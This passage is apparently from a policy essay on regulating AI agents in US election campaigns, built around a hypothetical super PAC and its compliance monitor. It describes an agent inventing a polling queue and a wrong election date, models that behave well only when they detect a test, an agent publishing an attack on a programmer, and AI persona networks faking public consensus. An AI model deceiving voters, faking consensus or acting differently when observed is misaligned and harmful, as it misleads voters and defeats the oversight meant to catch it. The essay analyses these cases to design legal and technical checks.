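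Hidden purposes are harder to handle. If the agent's goal is to win over undecided voters and its first text reads "We're running a short survey on health care", the monitor can compare the text with the goal and block it. The right response is less clear when the agent opens with a sincere question about health care and uses the answer to choose its arguments, which good canvassers also do. A sensible rule would prohibit false statements of purpose but not require the agent to announce its strategy, since few voters who receive a text from a political group will be surprised that it wants their vote.

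### Exploiting weakness

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known attempt to define manipulation in law. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. It has also banned systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Both bans apply only if the practice has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

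The agent's instructions may show an aim to exploit a vulnerability, and the action log records what personal data it used. The effect on any one voter can't be proven. An experiment with a control group can show that conversations moved opinions by four points on average, but it can't identify which voters would otherwise have decided differently. Harm is even harder to prove, because the Act's introductory text mentions physical, psychological and financial harm, and a vote cast for a different candidate doesn't obviously fit any of them. Article 5 would probably cover an agent that frightened sick people into donating their savings, but it may not cover one that only won their votes.

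Suppose an 81-year-old voter tells the agent that her husband died last month and that she can't afford to heat her house. The agent could describe the candidate's plan for heating bills, which is an ordinary response to her situation. Or it could write, "You're on your own now, and if Whitlock wins you'll be cold as well." Both replies use her poverty, so a check that only detects sensitive topics would treat them alike. A language model could probably tell these two apart, but many real replies would fall between them.

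Lakeshore Votes can avoid some of these judgements by withholding data on health, debt and bereavement from the agent, and by referring a conversation to a person when a voter volunteers such facts. EU Regulation 2024/900 similarly bans online political ads from profiling people with sensitive data such as their health or political opinions. Since personalisation added less than half a point in the largest experiment, a super PAC would probably lose little by following the rule on health data. It would lose far more by giving up data on political opinions, because a campaign uses that data to decide whom to contact at all.

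### What the companies forbid

AI companies set their own limits on political use of their models, and some of these limits are much stricter than the law. The companies revise their rules often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Company and rule | Operative words | A lawful act it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies (October 2025) | No "political campaigning, lobbying" | Sending a truthful text that asks for a vote |
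| Anthropic, usage policy (September 2025) | No "voter and campaign targeting", in the company's summary | Writing truthful appeals to fit individual voters' profiles |
| Google, generative AI policy (December 2024) | No "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes", made to deceive | Lying about how a bill passed, where no statute covers the lie |
| Meta, Llama use policy (2024) | No presenting output as "human-generated" | Signing an AI's texts with a volunteer's name, in most states |

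OpenAI's rule is the broadest and would prohibit nearly everything the example agent does. Anthropic had a similar ban on campaign content but narrowed it in 2025, saying it had hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Under the newer rule, a campaign could have Claude draft a speech, but using it to pick persuadable voters from a database and write to each of them would carry a much greater risk of breaking the rule. Google's and Meta's rules focus on deception and place few limits on honest campaigning. In 2023, Meta also barred political advertisers from making ads with the AI tools in its advertising products.

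An AI company can't fine a super PAC that breaks its rules, but it can close the group's account. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended a developer that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate, for a super PAC that supported him, even though the bot disclosed that it was AI. Losing access to a model in the last week of October could stop all of a group's texts, so its monitor should check for violations of the supplier's policy as well as the election code.

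### How the companies test and enforce their rules

Much of the published testing concerns political bias. In late 2025, Anthropic released a test that gives a model paired requests from opposite sides, such as an essay for and an essay against the same policy, and compares the quality of the answers. OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions, some neutral and some politically charged, on 100 topics. These tests can show that a model helps one party more than the other, but they don't measure whether a campaign can use the model to text voters in ways that break the rules.

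The companies also try to keep their chatbots from telling people how to vote, with mixed results. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), ChatGPT tells a West Virginia voter that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views, but offers to compare the candidates by his own criteria. Yale researchers had about 2,500 people in 35 states talk to four chatbots in October 2026. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study"), once users had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 percent of conversations and Claude in 40 percent. Matching a candidate to a voter's stated priorities is arguably a service rather than manipulation. The study didn't measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased.

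Businesses that build on the models meet fewer obstacles. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, in August 2025, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to argue their assigned side in every conversation. This shows that refusals by the models did not prevent political persuasion at scale, but it doesn't prove that the companies would allow a campaign to do the same, because the topics were immigration and the minimum wage rather than candidates. These businesses also normally connect through the programming interface, and Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may be inactive there.

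OpenAI applies a stricter check earlier, when customers train a model. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on their election data, OpenAI's service flagged the job as election-related and rejected it. They found no comparable block on training models for sales or social media. This kind of filter works because it can inspect the whole training file. A company that sees one request for "a friendly message about clinics" may not know that the customer is a super PAC, who will receive the message, or whether anyone will send it. Lakeshore Votes' own monitor has all three pieces of information, so it is better placed than the supplier to enforce the supplier's rule.

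### Should private rules be stricter than the law?

The main argument for stricter company rules is that nobody else is likely to act. Government can't ban most AI persuasion, listeners don't notice false claims, and rival campaigns have little reason to hold back alone. An AI company can set one standard for all its customers. It can also change the model itself, which no election agency can do.

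But this gives a few companies great power over political argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that if both sides in a contest depend on the same models, the developers could tilt the result by choosing which positions the models argue for. Some of these companies and their founders also spend heavily on elections. A super PAC that OpenAI suspended would have no vote on the policy and no constitutional claim, and it might reasonably wonder whether OpenAI had treated the other side's vendor the same way.

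A broad ban may also do the most harm to groups such as small charities and first-time candidates, which could use cheap, skilled persuasion to compete with rich opponents and are the least able to build their own systems. Determined groups can switch to models they download and run themselves. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues took a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of 12 possible replies. That made it about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's service, so the system still depended on OpenAI. To avoid any company's oversight, a group would have to train a downloadable model to pick the replies, which the study didn't test.

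The evidence supports narrow rules better than broad ones. Requiring accurate claims and honest disclosure of who is speaking addresses the clearest dangers in the experiments, takes little persuasive power away from a campaign, and gives monitors something to check. A ban on all campaigning blocks the nurse's accurate answers about her clinic as well as made-up claims. Companies that prefer the broad ban could at least publish how many political accounts they suspend, why, and which side those accounts supported, so that outsiders could judge whether they enforce the ban evenly.

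## Knowledge and intent when the actor is software

OpenAI's ban on political campaigning applies regardless of what the customer knows or wants, but many election laws make an act illegal only if the person had a particular state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. It is unclear what that means for software. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists intent among the human-centred legal concepts that do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems.

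### What each rule requires

The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on for their criminal laws, distinguishes four states of mind. A person acts purposely if they aim to cause the result, knowingly if they are aware of what they are doing, recklessly if they consciously ignore a serious risk, and negligently if they miss a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Election laws use several of these and add others.

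| Mental element | Example | Where a monitor could look |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | A foreign national gives to a candidate; a super PAC pays for a coordinated ad | Only the act matters |
| Reason to know | A committee accepts a foreign contribution | Warning signs in donor records and the action log |
| Recklessness | Colorado's deepfake rule; Maryland's civil claim over voting information | Skipped checks and ignored warnings |
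| Knowledge | Hawaii's ban on false reports about the time and place of voting | What the sender had read |
| Intent to deceive | Texas's deepfake ban | Instructions and drafts |
| Intent to impede voting | Minnesota's ban on false voting information, which also requires knowledge | Instructions and drafts |
| Agreement | The conspiracy law that prosecutors used against Douglass Mackey | Messages between the people involved |

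Suppose a group texts 5,000 voters the address of a school that no longer serves as a polling place. The voters are sent to the wrong place whatever the sender knew, but the legal result depends on the sender's knowledge and intent. If a staff member copied the address from an old list in good faith, the text probably breaks neither Minnesota's law nor Maryland's. If a colleague had warned that the list was out of date and the staff member used it anyway, that may be reckless enough for a civil suit in Maryland. If the staff member knew the school was closed and hoped the voters would give up, sending the text is a crime in Minnesota.

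Legislators draw these distinctions partly because people deserve less punishment for mistakes. A ban that punished honest errors would also discourage volunteers and newspapers from telling people where to vote.

State of mind also affects the penalty for breaking a campaign finance rule, even where the rule doesn't mention it. A super PAC that pays for a coordinated ad by mistake risks a civil fine. Somebody who breaks the same rule knowingly and wilfully faces up to five years in prison if the spending reaches $25,000 in a year.

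### Using the principal's state of mind

One way to apply these rules to an agent is to treat its acts as the principal's own and ask what the principal knew and wanted. Criminal law already does this with people under the innocent-agent doctrine, which holds that someone who gets an unwitting person to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it themselves. Blaming the software would hardly excuse a staff member who told an AI agent to text voters the wrong date, and the action log would contain the instruction.

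The approach fails when the instruction is general. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks for a report on market trends. The system sends out other AI agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for copying and may not have known about it, so a monitor that considered only the user's state of mind would find nothing wrong. The approach also gives principals a reason to be vague, because the less they specify, the less knowledge anyone can attribute to them.

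In an organisation, a strategist may decide what the agent should do and have an assistant type the instruction. The monitor then sees only what the assistant typed.

### Defining knowledge by the record

Another option is to define what an agent knows by what its records contain. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, suggest that an AI system could count as knowing any information it received while producing its answer. Courts already infer people's states of mind from outward facts, and New Jersey's highest court held in 1952 that a company has notice of what is in its own records. A super PAC could use this definition:

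```
agent_knows(fact) =
      the action log contains fact
   OR a lookup required for this kind of action
        would have returned fact
```

The second line covers agents that are deliberately kept ignorant. Without it, the super PAC Lakeshore Votes could disconnect its agent from the county's list of polling places, and the agent would never "know" that an address was false. Using the whole log also prevents Lakeshore Votes from keeping the agent ignorant by clearing its memory every night. But somebody has to decide which lookups to require, and a principal that wants an ignorant agent could leave out the important ones.

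The definition also counts some honest mistakes as lies. A model may receive the right address on page 300 of a county document and still write the wrong one. A monitor should block the text whether the error is a mistake or a lie, but the definition would be a harsh test for sending a person to prison.

Intent is harder to establish from a log. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and notes predicting that a text will send voters to the wrong place would be good evidence of intent. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that such notes may not show how the model reached its decision, so innocent-looking notes are weak evidence that intent was absent. Knowledge can sometimes substitute for intent, because tort law treats a person who knows that a result is substantially certain as intending it.

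This approach doesn't require settling whether software has beliefs. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports a poll on the question at a Cambridge meeting of more than 40 scholars. Most preferred to assign an AI system whatever mental state best explains its behaviour, rather than look for an inner experience. Many still doubted that AI systems have mental states at all.

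### Banning the act itself

The simplest approach is to drop the mental element. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss the offence of making a false written statement to obtain property, which normally requires the person to know that the statement is false or to be reckless about whether it is. An agent that never made such a statement would comply with the law whether or not it could "know" anything. They propose calling the version without a mental element "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the offence people commit.

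According to Lawfare, the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's manipulation ban cover AI systems that manipulate people, even if no human intended them to.

How much lawful activity this approach blocks depends on the act:

| Act, with no mental element | What else the ban would block |
|---|---|
| Sending false voting information | Very little, mainly jokes |
| Accepting a foreign national's money | Many lawful donations, because the committee would need proof of status from every donor |
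| Publishing a realistic deepfake | Labelled clips and some satire |
| Discouraging people from voting | Truthful attacks on a candidate, and calls for a boycott |

Banning the act is clearly the best choice for false voting information. It works badly for foreign donations, where defining knowledge by the record instead would let a committee accept money that shows no warning signs. It works worst for attempts to discourage voting, because only the method distinguishes a crime from ordinary campaigning.

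O'Keefe and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the ban applies only if a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. This would block fewer harmless acts, but somebody would have to judge what such a person would have expected.

### Who answers in law

A monitor only has to decide whether to block a message. If a prohibited message gets through, a court or agency has to decide who is responsible under existing rules that assume the participants are people.

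Coordination rules cover dealings with a candidate's legal agents as well as with the candidate. 11 CFR 109.3 defines a legal agent as "any person who has actual authority, either express or implied" to do certain things for a candidate or party, such as requesting an ad, taking a material part in choosing its audience, or providing information that helps someone make it. A campaign's AI agent could do all of these. But the definition of "person" in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 11. Federal Elections § 11.100.10 Person* covers only individuals, organisations and groups of persons, so it leaves out software. Under general agency law, a legal agent must also consent to act for the principal, which software arguably can't do.

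Suppose the campaign that Lakeshore Votes supports tells its AI agent to "stretch our ad budget", and that agent emails the super PAC's agent to ask for more ads in the north. The stronger reading is that the coordination rules cover this request, because they apply to requests by the candidate's committee itself, and a committee that sends a message through software has still sent it. Section 109.3, read literally, doesn't apply, because no person made the request on the campaign's behalf. The FEC doesn't appear to have ruled on the point. Lakeshore Votes' monitor should treat a message from the campaign's software as a message from the campaign.

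The campaign might object that it had told its agent never to contact outside groups. The FEC's *Definitions of "Agent" for BCRA Regulations on Non-Federal Funds or Soft Money* (2006) discusses people in a similar position. Actual authority comes from what a principal tells the legal agent, and apparent authority comes from what the principal leads outsiders to believe. The FEC left apparent authority out of its definition of "agent" because it didn't want campaigns to be held responsible for a "rogue or misguided volunteer".

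Critics feared that candidates would exploit this, but the FEC thought actual authority was broad enough to prevent it. If a candidate privately forbids a fundraising chair to solicit illegal money and the chair does it anyway, the candidate may still be liable, because raising money is the chair's job. A "wink and a nod" can also give authority, and candidates can't escape liability by keeping themselves ignorant. By analogy, a campaign that gave its agent an email account and a broad goal would get little protection from one line in the instructions forbidding illegal conduct. A stranger's bot that pretended to speak for the campaign wouldn't make the campaign liable.

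Responsibility is harder to assign for crimes that require knowledge or intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers an agent that decides by itself to commit a crime. The software can't be guilty because it isn't a legal person. The developer didn't foresee the crime, the user didn't intend it, and people the agent hired may not have known what they were helping with, so possibly nobody is liable. The paper cites a real agent that chose a harmful method, publishing an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

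A vendor that operates the agent, such as Tern Digital, would be in much the same position as the developer unless it had read the messages. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to use the system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. The goals the system pursued would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safeguards for reasonable care. If Tern sold a texting agent that never checked polling places, the missing check could help prove recklessness in Maryland, but not the knowledge that Minnesota's law requires.

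The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* favors treating AI as a tool and applying ordinary products-liability law. That law mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, so it would do little for a voter who was sent to the wrong polling place.

A super PAC can at least make responsibility easier to trace. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the law must be able to identify, for every act, whom an agent acts for and with what authority. Lakeshore Votes already needs to log who changed the agent's goals, to keep foreign nationals out of its decisions, and it should also log what each person had permission to authorise.

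### The proposal for law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties of their own. Their law-following AI would obey its principal but refuse illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out legal ones. The law would treat it as a "legal actor", which has duties but no rights, and would require the people who build and use it to ensure that it complies. They compare this to requiring a knife to retract its blade if it could detect an imminent murder, which they consider reasonable. They are mainly concerned with high-stakes uses such as government, where immunity often protects officials from lawsuits.

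Telling software to follow the law is, strictly speaking, meaningless at present, because the law currently imposes duties only on persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares it to telling cows to follow the law. One could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, but O'Keefe expects this comparison to work less well as agents copy themselves or talk to hundreds of people at once. Giving software its own legal duties would also help courts apply the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, because that rule requires a wrong by the employee, and software without duties cannot commit one.

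Some participants at the Cambridge workshop worried that this would distract attention from developers. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users would remain accountable. Other participants thought duties without rights would be unworkable, since a fair hearing might require a right to a lawyer or an appeal. Some also worried about enforcing every law perfectly, because legislators may have written some rules expecting officials to enforce them only occasionally.

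In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) considers the legal part of the proposal feasible. Spanish law already recognises bodies, such as investment funds, that are not legal persons but can be sued and fined. An AI agent could similarly have its own pool of money to pay fines. This might weaken the law for a super PAC such as Lakeshore Votes, which could put $5,000 in the pool and treat that as the most it could lose.

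Hernandez Delgado is more doubtful about the technology. Models sometimes behave well when they detect a test but differently afterwards, so an agent might only appear to follow the law. It might also follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Training it to respect the purpose requires the kind of value judgement that law-following AI was supposed to avoid. These are good reasons to keep a separate monitor even if the agent is trained to obey the law.

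Jones Walker summarises a less radical alternative by Gervais and Nay, who argue that the law can hold people and institutions responsible for an AI system's conduct without changing the system's legal status. That would probably achieve most of what election law needs. Giving the agent duties would still leave the problem of the mental element, because someone would have to define what it means for software to know that a polling place is closed.

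### An instruction to lower turnout

In October 2026, a staff member at Lakeshore Votes tells the organization's AI agent to "lower turnout among the opponent's supporters" in Minnesota. The opponent is Nora Whitlock, a candidate for governor. The agent finds her likely supporters in the voter file, looks up the election date (November 3), and drafts three text messages. The first truthfully attacks her vote to cut money for rural clinics. The second warns of a three-hour queue, which the agent has invented, at the recipient's polling place. The third says the election is on November 4.

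| Draft | Using the principal's state of mind | Defining knowledge by the record | Banning the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Invented queue | Unclear: the staff member wanted fewer votes but didn't know about the claim | Block only if the log shows that the claim is false, or a required lookup would | Block if the ban covers unsupported claims about voting |
| Wrong date | Unclear, for the same reason | Block: the lookup returned November 3 | Block |

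The truthful attack is lawful even if its only purpose is to discourage Whitlock's supporters from voting. A monitor that blocked every message with that purpose would prohibit a common form of negative campaigning.

If the wrong date goes out, Minnesota prosecutors have to prove both knowledge and intent. The staff member wanted fewer people to vote but didn't know what the text contained. The correct date was in the log, but prosecutors can't charge the agent because it isn't a person. No one person had both the knowledge and the intent. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what several employees knew to decide what their company knew. Combining a person's intent with a software log would extend that reasoning considerably.

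The case is easier to prove if the staff member read the drafts. It may also be easier if they suspected that the agent would lie and told Tern Digital to stop showing them drafts. Federal courts can treat a person as knowing something if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Not reading the messages doesn't meet that standard by itself. In Maryland, by contrast, giving such an instruction to an agent with no check on voting information might be reckless enough for a civil suit. The federal conspiracy law wouldn't cover a staff member whose only accomplice was the agent.

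The monitor should therefore examine the goal before the agent starts work. It could refer this goal to a lawyer, who might replace it with "persuade Whitlock's supporters not to vote for her, using only claims in our evidence file". The new goal is lawful and excludes the invented queue and the wrong date. But an agent told only to "win the county" could still invent a queue or give the wrong date, and that instruction would not alert the monitor, so the monitor also has to check each message.

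## Violations made up of many lawful acts

A person may give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, so an eighth gift of $500 breaks the limit even though it looks exactly like the first. A monitor that checks each message or payment separately would allow all eight. Other rules depend on the order of events, or on what a group of accounts does together. To enforce these rules, a monitor has to keep a record of earlier events, and sometimes it needs records that belong to someone else.

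### Adding up gifts from one donor

The $3,500 limit applied from November 6, 2024, to November 3, 2026, according to Inside Political Law (2025). The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) notes that the limit changes with inflation in odd-numbered years, so a monitor should store each limit with the dates it applies.

Let *T*(*d*, *c*, *e*) be the total that donor *d* has already given candidate *c* for election *e*. A new gift of *x* dollars is within the limit if

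*T*(*d*, *c*, *e*) + *x* ≤ $3,500

Identifying *d* is difficult because the donor under the law is whoever supplied the money, but a donation form shows only the name somebody typed. 52 U.S.C. 30122 prohibits making a contribution in another person's name, knowingly lending one's name for such a contribution, and knowingly accepting one. People who lend their names are called straw donors.

Suppose the Senate candidate's own campaign uses an agent to process donations. In October 2026 it receives five gifts for the general election:

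| Name on the account | Amount | What the campaign can see | Who supplied the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Hale | $3,500 | Home address, personal card | Martin |
| M. J. Hale | $1,000 | Office address, the same card | Martin |
| Joan Hale | $3,500 | Martin's home address, her own card | Joan, his wife |
| Kyle Byers | $3,500 | Works for Hale Roofing, his own card | Martin, who repaid him in cash |
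| Dana Ortiz | $3,500 | Works for Hale Roofing, her own card | Dana |

No single account exceeds the limit. If the monitor matches card numbers, it finds that Martin has given $4,500, which is $1,000 too much. His true total is $8,000, but the campaign has no record of the cash he handed to Byers.

The monitor could instead treat everyone who shares an address, card or employer as one donor. It would then count $15,000 from a single source and reject two lawful gifts. Dana gave her own money, and Political Law Briefing (2025) notes that a married couple may together give $7,000 per election.

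Byers's gift would be illegal even if Martin had given nothing else, because the straw-donor ban has no minimum amount. The ban also applies to gifts to super PACs, so Lakeshore Votes must consider who supplied the money even though it has no contribution limit to enforce.

Straw donations sometimes leave signs, such as several employees of one company giving the same amount within an hour from the same device. Colleagues at a fundraising dinner might do the same, so the monitor should refer these gifts to a person, who can ask the donors whether they used their own money. Checking identity documents doesn't help much. In one case the FEC settled, a fundraiser admitted to having a foreign national's contribution made in a US citizen's name. A copy of the citizen's passport would have satisfied the check for foreign money.

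A monitor on Martin's side might have more success. If Hale Roofing used an agent for both payroll and political donations, one log would contain a $3,500 bonus to Byers and, a day later, his $3,500 donation. Paying a bonus and making a donation are each lawful, so only the two entries together suggest a violation.

### Information that makes a later purchase illegal

On August 20, Lakeshore Votes' agent is planning a door-to-door canvass with the Senate campaign, as the FEC's 2024 opinion on canvassing allows. A campaign aide sends the agent a private list of 40 precincts where the candidate's support is slipping. On October 6, the agent buys $60,000 of online ads that name the candidate and aims them at those precincts.

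The canvass is legal under that opinion, but the ads are almost certainly coordinated because the list determined their audience. A monitor that read only the October order would see an ordinary ad.

The rule has to be a condition on the whole action log:

```
coordinated_purchase(ad, log) =
      ad meets a content standard
  AND log contains an earlier event x, where
          x is a discussion with the campaign
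            or its legal agents
      AND x conveyed private information about
            the campaign's plans or needs
      AND the information was material to ad
      AND ad depends on x
```

This version covers discussions with the campaign. For a common vendor, it would also need the 120-day limit. To apply the condition in October, the monitor must have stored:

- each message, file and search result the agent received, with its source and time
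- whether the information was public, with a copy of the public source
- which notes, summaries and audience lists drew on it
- each purchase, with its audience, price and approver

An agent's memory is a poor substitute for this record. A model that summarizes a long August conversation might keep "focus on these 40 precincts" but drop the name of the aide, and by October the list would look like the agent's own idea. Source labels like those for Tern Digital's firewall would prevent this if every summary kept them.

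Deciding what an ad "depends on" is also hard. A cautious monitor can count everything an agent has seen as a possible influence on its later actions, as Palumbo and colleagues do in FORGE. But the aide's list would then count as a possible influence on every ad the agent bought for the rest of the campaign, including ads in other precincts. This is another reason to give canvassing and advertising separate memories.

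Checking a contribution limit takes much less storage than checking for coordination, because the monitor needs only one running total per donor and election. To detect coordination, it has to keep nearly all messages, because nobody can tell in August which ones will matter in October. The super PAC may need them for years, since prosecutors generally have five years to bring campaign finance charges.

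### Many accounts controlled by one group

Suppose Lakeshore Votes' agent opens 1,000 social media accounts and presents each as a different resident of the state, such as a nurse or a dairy farmer. Each account posts an accurate criticism of the opponent's voting record. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with any one criticism, but readers would believe that 1,000 people had reached the same view independently.

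*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a more advanced version. The agents in a malicious AI swarm have lasting identities and memories, and they pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. They adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. The main danger the paper identifies is false consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many of their peers seem to hold it, and a crowd's judgement is informative only if its members think independently.

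The paper presents these harms as possible rather than established, and its historical example is fairly reassuring. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue, however, that human-run operations were slow and expensive, and that AI removes much of that constraint.

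Nobody has clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale, according to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first, and they distinguish swarms from networks of invented people that an operator manages centrally. AI companies have found several of those networks:

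- In 2025, Anthropic disrupted a commercial service that used Claude to run 100 political personas on Facebook and X. They engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, according to The Hacker News (2025).
- Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links an Istanbul company to a platform with about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies.
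- OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably run by a Chinese contractor, that posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. They posted links to genuine news stories.

Anthropic found no evidence that the Malaysian network had spread into real communities, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the data-centre posts. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, in the operations OpenAI exposed in October, false stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts. The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*. These cases suggest that having many accounts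 doesn't guarantee a large audience. But the companies can report only the operations they catch, so the evidence could be missing a more skilful network.

### Coordination without a plan

In simulations, AI agents can coordinate without anyone telling them how. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents. Ten of them had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts.

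The researchers varied what the ten campaigners knew and whether they met to plan. When the campaigners knew only their goal, 82 percent of their re-shares were of one another's posts. This rose to 96 percent when they also knew who their teammates were, and was about the same, 94 percent, when they held regular private meetings to agree on a strategy. Ordinary users re-shared each campaign post an average of 0.75, 1.02 and 1.19 times in these three conditions, respectively. The researchers ran each condition only three times, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

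A monitor that searched the agents' messages for an agreed plan could therefore miss a group that had no such plan. To detect such a group, it would have to compare the agents' actions or check whether somebody had given them a list of teammates.

Four accounts may not persuade better than one, however. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, showed groups of 12 simulated users the same number of adversarial posts, from either one account or four. On a scale from −3 to 3, four accounts moved opinions 0.057 points further than one account did among smaller models, and 0.040 points less among larger ones. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

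The listeners in this experiment were all AI models, and the topics were technology policies. Real people may care more about what their neighbours seem to think. The result still shows why researchers need to separate the number of accounts from the number of times people see the message, since a real network usually increases both.

### Laws on bots, foreign clients and robocalls

No federal election statute specifically bans one group from posing as 1,000 citizens. Several other laws apply to parts of such an operation:

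| Law | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Bots must not hide what they are in order to deceive people about a message's content and influence their vote | Smaller platforms, and accounts with substantial human involvement |
| Foreign Agents Registration Act | Legal agents doing political work in the United States for foreign clients must register, with some exceptions | Work for domestic clients, and most work done entirely abroad |
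| Federal robocall rules | Callers generally need consent to use AI voices in calls to mobile phones | Social media posts, and many political calls to landlines |
| FEC disclaimer rule | Paid online ads must name the payer | Unpaid social media posts |

California's law covers platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. It defines a bot as an account on which software produces all or substantially all of the posts. If a staff member approved and edited every post, Lakeshore Votes could argue that its accounts weren't bots. Even if the super PAC labeled all 1,000 accounts "automated," it could still hide that it controlled them all.

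*An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Congress and the states require labels on the chatbots and social media bots that candidates, parties and other political groups use. A label that also named the group would more directly address the false impression that many people are speaking. It would also be easy to check, because the monitor could compare the name on each account with the super PAC's name.

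Foreign operations carry more legal risk. In July 2024, the Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed network that used fake personas, including an American called Sue Williamson. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, prosecutors have used sanctions, money-laundering and foreign-agent laws against such operations, but only case by case. In January 2026, the department also created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and The Regulatory Review lists bot-disclosure laws among the potential targets. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires the largest platforms to assess the risk of coordinated fake accounts every year and to give approved researchers access to data.

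Federal limits on automatic dialling probably don't cover an agent that texts people from a list of registered voters. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the limits apply only to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. The Federal Communications Commission proposed stronger consent rules for AI-generated calls in August 2024, but Panditharatne and colleagues noted in February 2025 that it had not finished them.

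The largest gap is a domestic network that posts accurate opinions for free, like the nurse and the dairy farmer. A ban would have to avoid ordinary anonymous speech, which the Supreme Court protected in 1995 when it struck down Ohio's ban on unsigned campaign leaflets. Legislators could argue that using a pen name differs from inventing 1,000 supporters, because invented supporters mislead readers about public opinion. That argument seems reasonable, but under *Alvarez* a court would probably still ask what specific harm the lie caused.

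### What one operator can know

Lakeshore Votes' monitor could easily detect the super PAC's own fake citizens because it has a list of every account the agent controls. Outsiders see much less. An AI company sees the requests to its model but often not where the resulting posts appear. A social network sees the posts but not the instructions behind them, and neither company normally sees who paid.

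Operators can also divide their work among different companies' models. Anthropic found a man in Bangladesh rotating through 29 Claude accounts to produce fabricated news. He also had Claude write image prompts, which he probably gave to other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested the operation had gone ahead without it.

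Sharing a single number would sometimes be enough to detect a violation. An individual may give at most $10,000 a year to a state party and its district and local committees combined. If a donor gives $6,000 to the state party and $6,000 to a county committee, each gift looks legal to the committee that receives it. The two committees could detect the $2,000 excess by sharing the donor's total, without exchanging any messages.

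Identifying persona networks requires more evidence. AI companies already share lists of suspicious web addresses and accounts with one another and with the platforms. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, nonprofits and international bodies that would collect narrow, privacy-preserving evidence and publish verified incident reports. The observatory might link a request that one company refused to similar posts that appeared elsewhere a week later.

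### The price of sharing logs

Full action logs would make these connections easier to find, but they would also include what voters tell campaign agents about their illnesses, debts and immigration status, and about whom they oppose. A government that obtained the pooled logs could search them for its critics.

AI has made that kind of search easy. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes how a single Chinese religious-affairs intelligence office with an AI assistant replaced many teams of analysts and produced thousands of investigations a month. US law offers some protection against forced disclosure. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from making the civil rights group NAACP hand over its membership list, because exposure would deter people from joining. That ruling wouldn't stop a campaign or an AI company from sharing logs voluntarily.

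If the Senate campaign and Lakeshore Votes exchanged logs to check for coordination, the exchange could itself break the law against coordination, because the super PAC would receive the campaign's private plans. An independent body would have to compare the logs and report only the result.

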